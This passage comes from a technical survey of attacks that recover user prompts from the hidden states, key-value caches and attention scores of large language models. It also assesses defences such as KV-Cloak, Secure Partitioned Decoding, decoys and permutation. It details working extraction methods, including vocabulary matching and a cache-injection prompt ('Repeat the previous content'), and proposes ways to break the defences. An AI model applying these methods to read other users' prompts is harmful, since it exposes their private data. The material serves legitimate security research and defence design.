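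Dong and colleagues also cover attackers who don't have the exact weights. If the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the attacker can train a copy of the public model to imitate the target's states and then optimise against the copy. The best overlap score was only about 43, so keeping the fine-tuned weights secret helps against this method. It helps less against a model trained to translate states into text, which recovered 61% of short prompts exactly from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. However, the translator depended on prompts resembling its training data. After training on general instructions, it produced no meaningful text for coding prompts.

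Optimising one token at a time is more accurate. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, did this with the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. This rose to 97.5% when they doubled the optimisation steps and let the attack check up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison and was about 47 times faster than the most accurate version of their attack.

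Two other findings by Słowikowski and Majewski are more troubling for privacy than the success rate. The attack failed mainly on common function words and recovered content words almost perfectly. The attacker can also tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original. When they ran recovered prompts through the model again, the accumulated mismatch with the recorded states was about ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts containing an error than for correct ones. Any operator with the weights can use this check on the output of a learned attack, find the first wrong token and correct it by vocabulary matching.

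### Whether depth protects

Learned and optimisation-based attacks appear to recover fewer tokens from deeper hidden states, plausibly because each layer mixes in more context and moves the state further from the individual words. In Huang and colleagues' tests of inference without Talaria's protection, recovery fell from about 98–99% of tokens at layer 1 to 83–84% at layer 10. Vocabulary matching, however, recovers almost as many tokens from deeper layers as from early ones.

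| Attack and model | Attacker needs | Attacker trains | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary matching, Llama-3.1-8B | weights | nothing | 100% of prompts (layer 1) | 99.7% of prompts (layer 26) |
| Optimising all embeddings together, Llama-2-7B | weights | nothing | 53% of prompts (layer 2) | 4% of prompts (layer 32) |
| Token classifier on unfamiliar texts, Phi-3.5 | states from its own prompts | a classifier | 97% of tokens (layer 2) | 81% of tokens (after layer 32) |

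The reason is how each attack treats context. A hidden state is roughly the sum of one part due to its own token and another due to the tokens before it. For the classifier, the second part is noise, and it grows in later layers, where the clusters for different tokens spread out and overlap. In vocabulary matching, the operator has already recovered the earlier tokens and runs every candidate token after them. The candidate's hidden state and the recorded one then have the same context, so context no longer obscures the difference between tokens.

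Dong and colleagues' attack uses the model's weights but tries to recover all the tokens together, and it struggles at deeper layers because this optimisation problem is hard. Its token-overlap score for Llama-2-7B rose from 69 at layer 16 to 75 at layer 24, which would be odd if information about the prompt were steadily disappearing. They dismiss brute-force search as infeasible, but this is true only of searching for whole prompts, not of searching for one token at a time.

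The distances between states also don't suggest that depth hides the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances usually grow from layer to layer. Much of this growth is due to the vectors getting longer, as von Strauss points out, but after correcting for length the separation stays roughly constant across layers. Each trial takes more computation at deeper layers, since every candidate has to pass through more of the model, but SIPIT's total time rose only slightly between the first layer and the last.

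Keeping the first few layers inside the TEE and then sending plain hidden states to the accelerator therefore adds very little protection against an operator who knows the weights. If the TEE offloads work from every layer, depth doesn't matter, because the operator can attack whichever layer is easiest.

### When the operator sees only some of the tokens

Vocabulary matching relies on having a state for every token. *Cascade* (2025), by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, who also published the attack, proposes a defence that divides a prompt's tokens among several computers so that none receives the states of all the tokens. Some computers do the work that treats each token separately, and others compute attention on parts of the queries, keys and values. Because the data isn't encrypted, Cascade is up to 100 times faster than secure multi-party computation.

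Suppose one computer holds only the third, fifth and tenth states of a 12-token prompt. Its owner has to guess the first three tokens together, trying every combination and comparing the result with the third state. With a vocabulary of size V, that takes up to V³ trials. The fifth state then requires up to V² trials and the tenth up to V⁵. For Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, V⁵ is about 10²⁷, which is too many to try. The last two tokens can't be recovered by matching, because none of the three states depends on them.

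In general, the largest gap between known states determines how much computation an attack takes. Thomas and colleagues estimate that a gap of three, with two unknown states between neighbouring known ones, is probably enough to stop any real attacker. If the injectivity theorem applies, the tenth state in the example still determines all ten tokens. Cascade leaves that information in place but makes extracting it take a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single last-token state as an open problem.

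The estimate seems to overstate the difficulty of recovering ordinary prose, because V³ counts every combination of tokens, including implausible ones. If each of the three unknown tokens is among the proposal model's 100 most likely, there are only a million combinations. Trying them all takes less than seven hours at the original attack's speed of about 5,000 trials in two minutes. This shortcut would not work on a random password that spans the gap.

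A computer's owner may also be able to recover the tokens whose states it holds without searching for them. Cascade resisted two earlier learned attacks, which both fine-tune a transformer to reconstruct text from states. But the token classifier needs no neighbouring states, so it would presumably recover most of these tokens. With every third state visible, that would be close to a third of the prompt, and it would leave fewer unknowns in each gap.

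An attacker can also use a single hidden state to recognise a prompt from a list of candidates. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested this with one middle-layer state from Mistral-7B and a list of 500 possible texts. For three of the four kinds of noise tried, the attacker picked the right text 93–95% of the time, even when the noise was strong enough to severely distort the model's predictions.

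Like secure multi-party computation, Cascade depends on separate owners who don't pool what they see, so it doesn't carry over directly to split inference. A TEE could create the same gaps by withholding some tokens' rows from the accelerator. But to leave a gap of three throughout the prompt, it would have to process two of every three rows itself, leaving the accelerator only a third of the work.

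## What attention scores and the key-value cache reveal

If attention stays inside the TEE, the TEE has to store the KV cache and do the attention arithmetic, and both grow with the conversation. With Llama-2-7B's dimensions, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 50 gigabytes. This growth is a reason to move the cache into the accelerator's memory, or to compute attention there as well. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud services that store the cache outside the TEE to increase throughput. An operator who can read an undisguised cache can recover the prompt about as easily as from hidden states.

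### From keys and values back to hidden states

Let xᵢ be the row of X for the token at position i, meaning the normalised hidden state that enters the attention step. The layer computes that token's key and value as

kᵢ = xᵢ W_K Rᵢ and vᵢ = xᵢ W_V,

where Rᵢ is the rotation for position i. The operator knows all three matrices. Rotating by the opposite angles undoes Rᵢ. In Llama-2-7B, W_K and W_V are square, so as long as they are invertible,

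xᵢ = kᵢ Rᵢ⁻¹ W_K⁻¹ = vᵢ W_V⁻¹.

The operator can identify the tokens from either the keys or the values alone. In the first layer, xᵢ depends only on the token, so the operator can find the token by looking up its row in a table of all possible rows. In later layers, xᵢ is an ordinary hidden state, and the operator can identify its token by vocabulary matching.

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to keep the cache small. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads of 128 columns each, so W_K maps the 4,096 numbers in xᵢ to 1,024. Solving for xᵢ from the keys alone therefore gives 1,024 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which leaves 3,072 dimensions undetermined. Using the keys and values together gives 2,048 equations and leaves 2,048 dimensions undetermined.

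The operator therefore can't solve for xᵢ algebraically, but this hardly protects the prompt, because xᵢ has a limited set of possible values. In the first layer, it is one of 128,256 known vectors, so the operator can multiply each of them by W_V in advance and look up the recorded vᵢ in the resulting table. In a later layer, the operator can do vocabulary matching on the recorded keys. Two candidates would be confused only if their hidden states differed almost entirely in the directions that W_K discards. This should be very rare, because each key has 1,024 numbers to distinguish the 128,256 candidates.

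### Three attacks on real caches

Luo and colleagues tested three attacks for recovering text from a key-value cache, using 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The inversion attack solves the equations above, using least squares where the matrix isn't square, and looks up the nearest token. The collision attack is vocabulary matching with cache entries in place of hidden states. The injection attack loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and appends an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to get the model to output the cached text.

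The table gives the results as BERTScores, which measure how close the recovered text is in meaning to the original. Text with the same meaning scores 1, and unrelated text scores below about 0.1. For the last two models, the attacker had the weights of a related model instead of those of the model being attacked.

| Model attacked | Inversion, first layer | Collision: first, middle, last layer | Collision with tuned threshold, same layers | Injection, all layers |
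|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.45, 0.77, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.88, 0.79, 0.89 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.78, 0.67, 0.82 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.87, 0.65, 0.76 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.92, 0.55, 0.78 | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using the original's weights | 0.08 | 0.64, 0.49, 0.64 | 0.89, 0.26, 0.76 | 0.61 |
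| Llama-2-7B, using LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.07 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.09 |

Inversion worked perfectly on the first layer of LLaMA-7B, whose matrices are square, and failed on most of the models with grouped-query attention. Llama-3.2-1B is an exception. Luo and colleagues explain it by the high rank of the model's projection relative to its width, but the dimensions don't support this. The projection reduces 2,048 numbers to 512, a quarter as many. Inversion failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which keeps the same proportion, and on Llama-3.2-3B, which keeps a larger one.

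In the middle and last layers, inversion failed even on LLaMA-7B, with scores below 0.1. The equations still hold in these layers, but the last step of the attack fails because it looks up a deep hidden state in a table of first-layer vectors. An operator who followed the inversion with vocabulary matching would not have this problem.

The plain collision attack made many mistakes because it stopped searching early. It tried candidates in batches of 256, most likely first, and stopped at any whose distance from the recorded key was more than three standard deviations below its batch's average. About 0.13% of wrong tokens also pass that test. If the right token is ranked 64th, the chance that a wrong token ranked above it ends the search first is roughly 8%. After such a mistake, every later guess starts from the wrong context.

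Luo and colleagues removed nearly all of these errors by running known texts through the model, measuring how far correct and incorrect tokens typically lie from the recorded key, and setting the threshold to match. An operator who has the weights can do this at any time, or can check the whole vocabulary and take the closest token. The attack needs the cache of only one layer, and on Llama-3.2-1B the plain version took about five seconds per conversation. Searching only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut this to about two seconds and kept 96% of the accuracy.

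The last two rows of the table apply to an outsider without the exact weights. Fine-tuning changed the model so little that much of the text could still be recovered with the original's weights, although the tuned threshold worsened recovery in the middle layer. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B have the same shape but were trained separately, and the weights of one were useless for recovering text from the other.

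Injection is less accurate, but it takes only one run of the model, and the attacker doesn't have to compare any numbers. It needs every layer's cache, which an operator hosting the cache has. Luo and colleagues argue that it would also work if the system had dropped less important entries from the cache to save memory.

Adding noise to the cache and leaving it there is a poor defence. Luo and colleagues added enough Gaussian noise to reduce LLaMA-7B's score on a reading-comprehension test from 65% to zero, but the tuned collision attack still recovered text with a BERTScore of 0.99 from the cache's last layer.

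### KV-Cloak

Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak for a TEE that stores its cache in memory the operator can read. Serving software usually stores the cache in blocks of 16, 32 or 64 tokens. For one head, the keys in a block form a matrix K with b rows, one for each token, and d columns. KV-Cloak stores

K′ = S P (K + A) M

in its place. A is a secret additive mask, P shuffles the rows, S is a secret matrix that mixes them, and M is a secret matrix that mixes the columns. The TEE draws a new P for every block and never stores it. S, A and M stay the same. Values get the same treatment.

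To read a block back, the TEE multiplies by S⁻¹ on the left and M⁻¹ on the right, which leaves the shuffled rows of K + A. The entries of A are several times larger than any key, so their positions identify each row, and the TEE can subtract the matching row of A. The TEE doesn't need to restore the row order, because each key already contains its position through the rotary encoding and attention sums the same terms in any order.

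The shuffle is needed because the operator could otherwise find S and M easily. It could submit two prompts as a customer, choosing them so that it knows the difference ΔK between their keys. Without the shuffle, the stored blocks would differ by SΔKM. With enough of these differences, the operator could solve for S and M, up to a scale factor, in about b²d + bd² steps. Luo and colleagues estimate that the shuffle multiplies this work by b!, the number of possible row orders, and consider the resulting attack infeasible.

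Trying every order is feasible for the common block size of 16 tokens, but not for blocks of 64. There are 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, possible orders of 16 tokens, and with d = 128 the search takes an estimated 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Ignoring constant factors, one data-centre GPU could do that in about a day.

KV-Cloak adds little overhead because most of the column mixing needs no extra computation at run time. The provider multiplies M into the model's weights beforehand, so that the layer directly produces KM, and adjusts the query weights to keep every attention score the same. With rotary encoding, M must commute with the rotations, so it can only rotate and scale the pairs of columns that the encoding rotates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining work took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the prefill time, and the secret matrices took up less than a megabyte. Accuracy on two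 standard benchmarks was practically unchanged.

Luo and colleagues compare this with about three seconds per gigabyte for AES, the standard cipher. That is very slow for AES, since one ordinary server core can encrypt several gigabytes a second. If the TEE only stores the cache in untrusted memory, conventional encryption may be fast enough, and its security is far better understood.

All three attacks failed against KV-Cloak, with BERTScores of about 0.1 or less. But these attacks compare the stored rows with ordinary keys or feed them to an ordinary model, without trying to undo the obfuscation. Luo and colleagues assume that the secret matrices stay inside a TEE. They don't test an operator who sees the altered weights, as the operator would if the TEE sent the key and value projections to an untrusted accelerator.

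In that case the operator can recover M immediately, because it has the original W_K and reads W_K M from the accelerator. Each pair of columns in M involves only two unknown numbers, and one row of the weights gives two equations for them.

The rest of the cover then seems to follow. In the experiments S is orthogonal, so SᵀS is the identity matrix, and both S and P cancel in the product

K′ᵀK′ = (KM + A)ᵀ(KM + A).

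The operator can submit a few prompts as a customer, compute KM for each, and subtract one of these products from another. This cancels AᵀA and leaves equations that are linear in A. Once the operator has A and M, it can identify the tokens in another customer's block one at a time, without guessing the shuffle. For each candidate token, it multiplies the key by M, adds the token's row of A, and checks whether the result is a combination of the block's 16 stored rows. The right token passes this test, and a wrong one almost never does. Rounding errors would complicate this, but they would increase the work by far less than a factor of 16!, the number of possible shuffles.

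KV-Cloak may well be secure against an operator who knows the original weights and sees only the stored cache. Even then, the operator can compute K′ᵀK′ to get equations that don't involve the shuffle, so the number of possible shuffles, b!, is not a safe estimate of the work needed to break it. KV-Cloak can't protect attention that runs on the accelerator, because whoever computes attention has to remove S and A first.

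### What attention scores give away

An operator who sees the queries and keys can compute the attention scores. The scores are a separate leak when the operator can get them without seeing the original queries and keys. This happens when a masking scheme disguises the queries and keys but preserves their products, as KV-Cloak's column mixing does, or when the TEE computes the scores and leaves the softmax or the weighted sum to the accelerator.

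In the first layer, the input to attention depends only on the token. If token a is at position i and token b at an earlier position j, one head's score for the pair is

s(a, b, i − j) = x_a W_Q R_{i−j} W_Kᵀ x_bᵀ / √128.

Here x_a and x_b are the normalised embeddings of the two tokens, W_Q and W_K are that head's columns of the weight matrices, and R_{i−j} is the net effect of rotating by one position's angles and back by the other's, which depends only on the distance between the positions. The operator knows everything in this formula except the two tokens.

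The score of a token with itself depends on only one unknown token, because the distance is zero and the rotation disappears. Each of the 32 heads gives one such score, so the operator can make a table with 32 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, or about 4 million in total for Llama-3.1-8B. Looking up the diagonal entries of the score matrices in this table should then reveal the whole prompt without any search.

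Sending the attention weights after the softmax instead of the raw scores helps only a little. Softmax divides all the exponentiated scores in a row by the same total, so the logarithm of the ratio of two weights is the difference between their scores. Prompts normally begin with a known marker, so the second row involves only one unknown token and each later row adds one more. The operator can therefore work out the tokens one row at a time. In deeper layers the scores also depend on context, but the operator can still match rows of the score matrix against the vocabulary.

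Even someone without the model's weights can learn a good deal from the pattern of attention scores. The size of the matrix gives the length of the prompt. The causal mask leaves one entry in the first row, two in the second and so on, which gives the order of the tokens. In the first layer, a repeated token has the same score with itself each time, in every head, so equal diagonal entries mark repeated tokens, as repeated symbols do in a simple substitution cipher. If a server packs several prompts into one matrix, the masked blocks between them show where each begins and ends. Trained models also tend to give the first token a large weight, which can mark the start of a conversation when the mask doesn't.

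These derivations assume exact scores, and rounding will make some of the comparisons less precise. Luo and colleagues mention attention weights among the intermediate data that may leak sensitive information, but all three of their attacks use the key-value cache.

### Secure Partitioned Decoding

Attention can also be split by token between the TEE and the provider, so that the prompt's keys and values never leave the TEE. Gim, Li and Zhong (2024) call their version Secure Partitioned Decoding in *Confidential Prompting*. They designed it to avoid giving each user a separate confidential virtual machine with its own copy of the model, which wastes memory. A 13-billion-parameter model takes 27 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU can serve at most three users that way.

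In this design, each user's virtual machine runs prefill on the prompt and keeps the resulting private cache. The virtual machine needs the model's weights only for this step. The provider then generates the response and stores the keys and values of the response tokens in its own public cache. Generating each new token requires both caches.

Softmax makes this division possible without any loss of accuracy. For one head and one query q, the TEE computes two things from the private keys and values:

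s_pvt = Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√128) and a_pvt = (1/s_pvt) Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√128) vⱼ.

The provider computes s_pub and a_pub from the public cache in the same way. The result of ordinary attention over all the tokens is

a = (s_pvt a_pvt + s_pub a_pub) / (s_pvt + s_pub).

This holds because s_pvt a_pvt and s_pub a_pub add up to the full weighted sum before division, and s_pvt + s_pub is the full softmax denominator. Gim and colleagues call a_pvt a private attention score, but it is a weighted average of value vectors, not a score for a pair of tokens.

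With Llama-2-7B's dimensions, the following crosses the boundary at every layer for each new token:

| Direction | Quantity | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Provider to TEE | the new token's queries, q | 32 × 128 = 4,096 |
| TEE to provider | averages over the private values, a_pvt | 32 × 128 = 4,096 |
| TEE to provider | private softmax totals, s_pvt | 32 |

Before decoding begins, the provider also needs the first response token and its position, which normally reveals the prompt's length. Each layer takes one round trip and about 8,200 numbers, an eighth of what crosses when the TEE sends out every weight multiplication. In tests on an NVIDIA H100, the full system with decoys had a fifth of the latency of separate virtual machines.

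Gim and colleagues claim that a_pvt doesn't expose the prompt unless the attacker has unlimited computing power. That seems too optimistic if the provider knows the weights, because it can guess a prompt, run prefill on it, apply the recorded queries and check whether the averages match. This is practical whenever most of the prompt is a known form.

The provider may be able to recover the prompt's tokens from the first layer without guessing whole prompts. Value vectors in this layer depend only on the token, not on position or context, so every a_pvt is a weighted average of vectors from a table the provider already has. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key-value head, so for a prompt with 100 different tokens, 25 response tokens give the provider 100 different averages of the same 100 value vectors. These averages will normally span the same 100-dimensional space as the value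 vectors. The provider can then identify the prompt's tokens by checking which vectors in the table lie in that space. Other tokens' vectors almost never will, because the full space has 128 dimensions.

Once the provider knows the tokens, it can solve for each token's weight in every average. Multiplying a weight by s_pvt and taking the logarithm gives the first-layer score. For a token that occurs once, the only unknown in that score is its distance from the query, so the provider can recover the token order. Tokens that receive very little attention could be lost to rounding, and the test fails once a prompt contains 128 or more different tokens, because their value vectors span the whole space. Short prompts still appear vulnerable to ordinary linear algebra.

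### Decoy prompts

Gim and colleagues expect some reconstruction, so they add decoys to limit the damage. The TEE marks the sensitive parts of a prompt, such as names and dates, and makes λ copies with plausible substitutes in their place. It processes all λ + 1 prompts side by side. The provider sees λ + 1 sets of private averages and generates λ + 1 responses, and only the user and the TEE know which one is real. The idea comes from chaffing and winnowing, an older technique for hiding a message among fakes that the recipient can recognise and discard.

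With λ decoys, the provider's chance of picking the real prompt is at most ε + 1/(λ + 1), where ε allows for imperfect substitutes. With nine decoys and a small ε, this upper bound is about 10%.

This bound depends on the provider finding the decoys as plausible as the original. The TEE can make them look equally likely as text, but the provider may know things about the user that aren't in the text. Suppose ten versions of a medical note each contain a different name, and the provider knows which town the clinic is in. If that makes one name ten times as likely as each of the others, the chance of a correct guess rises from 10% to 53%. Gim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more statistical information about the prompts is more likely to succeed. If the same patient appears in two conversations with fresh decoys each time, the provider may also be able to identify the real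 name because it may be the only one in both sets.

The decoys don't hide anything outside the marked parts, because that text is the same in every copy. If the provider can reconstruct the prompts, it can still read a note about an unannounced merger, even if it is uncertain of the companies' names. Adding decoys also takes more computation and memory, since each needs its own cache and response.

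### The response and the later design

Gim and colleagues acknowledge that Secure Partitioned Decoding leaves the response unprotected. Huang and colleagues compared it with Talaria and found that, under Secure Partitioned Decoding, their attack on data from the decoding phase recovered 97.5% of response tokens on average, the same as with no protection. The provider has the full response even without an attack, because it chooses each token. The response can also reveal much of the prompt. A summary of a clinical note contains most of the note's sensitive information, and a request to correct a letter returns nearly the whole letter.

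Talaria avoids this by keeping attention, the KV cache and token selection inside the TEE, and sending out only masked weight multiplications. It gives up the main attraction of Secure Partitioned Decoding: the provider can run the model normally on unmasked data and serve many users in one batch.

The later version of *Confidential Prompting* describes a system called Petridish, which keeps the partitioned attention but runs the provider's half inside a confidential virtual machine too. One process per user handles the prompt and its private attention, and a shared process generates tokens for everyone. Users and the provider both trust the machine's operating system to keep the processes apart and to restrict what they can send out. This protects the response from an operator outside the machine, but it requires the hardware protection to cover the accelerator too, so Petridish is no longer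 suited to a GPU whose memory the operator can read.

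## Hiding activations by permuting them

A TEE can disguise a matrix by shuffling its entries, which takes little computation because it moves numbers without changing them. Unlike with additive masks or mixing matrices, the accelerator can also compute nonlinear steps on the shuffled data, so less of each layer has to stay in the TEE. But the values remain visible, and an operator who knows the weights can usually identify a token from its values, whatever their order.

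### Which steps work on shuffled data

A permutation matrix π has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a matrix by π on the left shuffles its rows, and multiplying on the right shuffles its columns. The transpose πᵀ restores the original order. If a function f acts on each entry separately, as the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block does, then

f(Xπ) = f(X)π.

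The accelerator computes the left-hand side, and the TEE unshuffles the result to get f(X). Mathematicians call this property equivariance. RMS normalisation has it too, as long as the learned column scales get the same shuffle, because a row's root mean square doesn't depend on the order of its entries. Nor does the total by which softmax divides. *Amulet* (2025), a scheme for protecting weights, uses this to run a whole attention head on shuffled tokens:

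softmax(πQKᵀπᵀ/√d) πV = π softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

The causal mask and rotary position encoding are harder to handle. The pattern of masked scores reveals the token order, and rotary encoding requires knowing each token's position and which columns are paired. The TEE must therefore do these steps itself or reveal part of the permutation.

Designs differ in what they shuffle. The TEE can shuffle the tokens (the rows of H), the coordinates within each row, or both. When it shuffles coordinates, it can use a separate permutation for each row. Another option, used in STIP, is to shuffle the weights to match the data. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) protects a model's weights similarly, by permuting each layer so that it works only on input shuffled with the matching secret.

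### The counting argument

The usual argument for permutation is that there are too many possible orders to try. *PermLLM* applies this argument to the attention scores for a new token, which form a matrix with one row for each of h heads and one column for each of n tokens. Shuffling the entries within each row and then the rows themselves allows h!(n!)ʰ arrangements. With at least 32 heads, that is more than 32!, which exceeds 2¹¹⁷. There are more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ ways to order 4,096 coordinates, and *PermLLM* concludes that the chance of guessing the right permutation is negligible.

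The operator doesn't need to know the permutation, however many are possible. A simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, about 2⁸⁸, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles because substitution preserves letter frequencies. Permuting a hidden state likewise preserves all its values and changes only their order.

Suppose a hidden state has only four numbers, and the TEE sends them in a secret order. The operator runs the model on two candidate tokens, "cat" and "dog", and sorts all three lists:

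| | Original order | Sorted | Total difference from the recorded list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 2.11, 0.30, −1.19, 0.70 | −1.19, 0.30, 0.70, 2.11 | |
| "cat" | 0.70, −1.20, 0.30, 2.10 | −1.20, 0.30, 0.70, 2.10 | 0.02 |
| "dog" | 0.50, −0.90, 1.40, 0.10 | −0.90, 0.10, 0.50, 1.40 | 1.40 |

The token is "cat", and the remaining 0.02 is rounding error. The operator never tried any of the 24 possible orders. With four numbers, two tokens might have nearly the same sorted list by chance, but this is very unlikely with thousands.

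### Recovering shuffled prompts

Thomas and colleagues use this comparison to extend vocabulary matching to shuffled data. If the TEE has shuffled only the coordinates, the only change to the attack is that the operator sorts the recorded state and each candidate's state before measuring the distance between them.

If the TEE has shuffled the tokens, the operator doesn't know which row to match first. But only one row depends on a single token, so the operator runs every one-token prompt and compares each result with every row. The match gives the first token and its row. The operator sets that row aside, tries every two-token prompt that begins with the recovered token, and continues until no rows are left. When the TEE has shuffled both tokens and coordinates, the operator combines the two methods. Sorting and the extra comparisons take far less computation than running the model on each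 candidate.

Thomas and colleagues tested each version the same way they tested their attack on plain hidden states. The table gives the number of arrangements for a matrix of 50 rows and 4,096 columns.

| What is shuffled | Possible arrangements | Prompts recovered perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 × 10⁶⁴ | essentially 100% |
| Coordinates of each token | about 10⁶⁵¹⁰⁰⁰ | above 99% in earlier layers, slightly fewer in later ones |
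| Tokens and coordinates | 10⁶⁴ times as many again | 99.0–99.9% for Gemma, 97.6–98.9% for Llama |
| Any entry to any place | about 10⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ | no attack demonstrated |

Shuffling coordinates makes the attack slightly less reliable because sorting brings different states closer together. Two states may have large values in different places, and sorting lines those values up.

Shuffling only the tokens protects the prompt even less than the table suggests. The token classifier described earlier identifies most tokens from their individual hidden states, so shuffling the rows doesn't affect it. The operator would at least get an unordered list of the words in the prompt, including any names.

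Thomas and colleagues also tried to make permutation more secure by adding noise to Gemma's input embeddings. They scored the recovered text by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of it appears in the original in the same order, from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.07 for all three kinds of shuffling, with no measurable loss on a broad benchmark. Ten times as much noise reduced the model's benchmark score to 6% of normal. Adding a random extra embedding at the start of the prompt was less effective and gave ROUGE-L scores of 0.17 to 0.19. Reducing the model's weights to 4 bits gave scores of 0.71 to 0.84.

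They call the combination of permutation and slight noise a potential solution but warn that a better attack might defeat it. There is good reason to expect one, because the attack still scored 0.93 with the same noise and no shuffling, so the noisy rows contain nearly enough information to identify every token. Shuffling the tokens removes nothing from the rows, which suggests that the score of 0.07 with both noise and shuffling reflects an early mistake in the search. An attack that tracked several possible orders might do much better.

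### When any entry can move anywhere

The only permutation scheme that Thomas and colleagues did not break lets any entry of the matrix move to any row and column. Their attack fails because no row stays intact for the operator to sort. PermLLM uses this scheme for functions that act on each entry separately. It doesn't work for normalisation and softmax, which need each row's entries to stay together.

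Even with this arrangement, an operator can recognise a prompt by running a guess, sorting all 204,800 values in the resulting matrix, and comparing them with the sorted values from the TEE. For the clinic's form described earlier, the operator would find the diagnosis with fifty such comparisons.

The operator may also be able to recover the prompt one token at a time, depending on the numerical precision. The operator can compute the 4,096 values of a candidate first token and check whether all of them occur somewhere in the shuffled matrix. At 16-bit precision this check is weak, because so few distinct values are possible that most of a wrong token's values would be there too. At 32 bits, a wrong token would almost certainly have many values missing from the matrix, so the operator could extend the prompt token by token, as in ordinary vocabulary matching. This attack is based on a calculation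 and has not been tested.

The protection is weaker still during decoding, when each conversation contributes one row at a time. Permuting the entries of a single row only shuffles its coordinates, so the sorting attack works again if the operator already knows the earlier text. The TEE could prevent this by shuffling the rows of many conversations together.

### Permuted copies of public weights

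Shuffling the weights creates a separate weakness that doesn't depend on the prompt. An operator with the original weights can match them to the shuffled copy and recover the permutation. If the TEE has shuffled both rows and columns, the operator first sorts the entries within each row of both matrices, which removes the effect of the column shuffle, and then matches the rows. After putting the rows back in order, the operator can match the columns directly. Drawing a new permutation for every request doesn't help, because the accelerator needs the newly shuffled weights and the operator can compare those with the originals too.

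In *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023) designed STIP for a company that develops a model but rents servers to run it. The developer shuffles the weights, gives them to the server, and tells users how to shuffle their inputs and unshuffle the outputs. Yuan and colleagues decided against shuffling tokens because a short prompt has too few possible orders. They also avoided using one permutation for the whole model, since anyone with a single input and its shuffled version could work out that permutation. STIP therefore uses up to three permutations per layer and keeps most of them from users.

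The extra permutations don't help if the server's operator has the original weights, because the operator can recover each permutation by comparing matrices. Fine-tuning the model in private probably doesn't prevent this. The earlier attack on column-shuffling schemes matched fine-tuned columns to their public originals because fine-tuning had changed them so little. Yuan and colleagues motivate their work with two services, a campus security chatbot and an in-car assistant, and both use models fine-tuned from open weights.

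The server may not need the original weights. As Thomas and colleagues point out, it can run candidate tokens through the shuffled model and compare the shuffled states. It lacks only the embedding table, which STIP gives to users. In many models, that table is the transpose of the final weight matrix, and the server has a shuffled copy of that matrix. In other models, the server can collect embeddings from users' requests over time.

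STIP also exposes the true attention scores, because the permutations of Q and K cancel in QKᵀ. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is by a different team from the one behind the cache attacks, recovered text from these scores in the first layer of two older models, with ROUGE-L scores of 1.00 for BERT-Large and 0.97 for GPT-2 Large.

*A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes KV-Shield, which protects the KV cache on a phone from a malicious app that reads keys and values left in the GPU's fast local memory. When the model starts, KV-Shield shuffles the columns of the query, key and value weights, so the GPU produces only shuffled keys and values. A TEE keeps the permutation and unshuffles the output of attention. In a slow prototype, unshuffling took 4.3 seconds per layer for a model with a width of 4,096.

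Yang and colleagues state that an attacker without the permutation can't reconstruct the conversation, but they don't prove it. They also assume the attacker can work out which open model is running. An operator who can read the GPU's main memory also has the shuffled weights and can recover the permutation from them. Even the malicious app, which sees only the cache, could sort the recorded keys and match them against those of candidate tokens.

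### PermLLM and Centaur without a TEE

PermLLM and Centaur weren't designed for split inference, and their trust assumptions affect what the attacks on them prove.

PermLLM involves a user, a model provider and a helper that prepares random numbers in advance. The user and provider split the data into random-looking shares and compute the linear steps on those shares. For nonlinear steps, the user receives the shuffled values and computes on them directly, which avoids most of the heavy cryptography. A 6-billion-parameter model produced a token about every three seconds over a simulated connection between cities.

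Thomas and colleagues list PermLLM among the schemes their attack breaks, arguing that any party who receives the shuffled states can reverse them. But in PermLLM that party is the user, who already knows the prompt and normally lacks the weights needed for vocabulary matching. The attack therefore refutes PermLLM's claim that shuffled states are safe to reveal, but it doesn't expose prompts to the provider. If a TEE sent the same shuffled values to an untrusted accelerator, the operator would have both the values and the weights, and the attack would apply in full.

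Centaur is closer to the TEE setting. The model developer gives shuffled weights to a cloud platform, which corresponds to the operator of an untrusted accelerator, and the two hold shares of the user's data. For each nonlinear step, the developer sends its share to the platform, which then sees the complete shuffled values. (Thomas and colleagues describe the developer as the one who sees them.) Centaur assumes that the platform colludes with neither the developer nor a client, because the developer has the original weights and every client receives the input permutation. The platform stores one set of shuffled weights, so its clients presumably share that permutation. If they do, an operator could obtain it by signing up as a customer.

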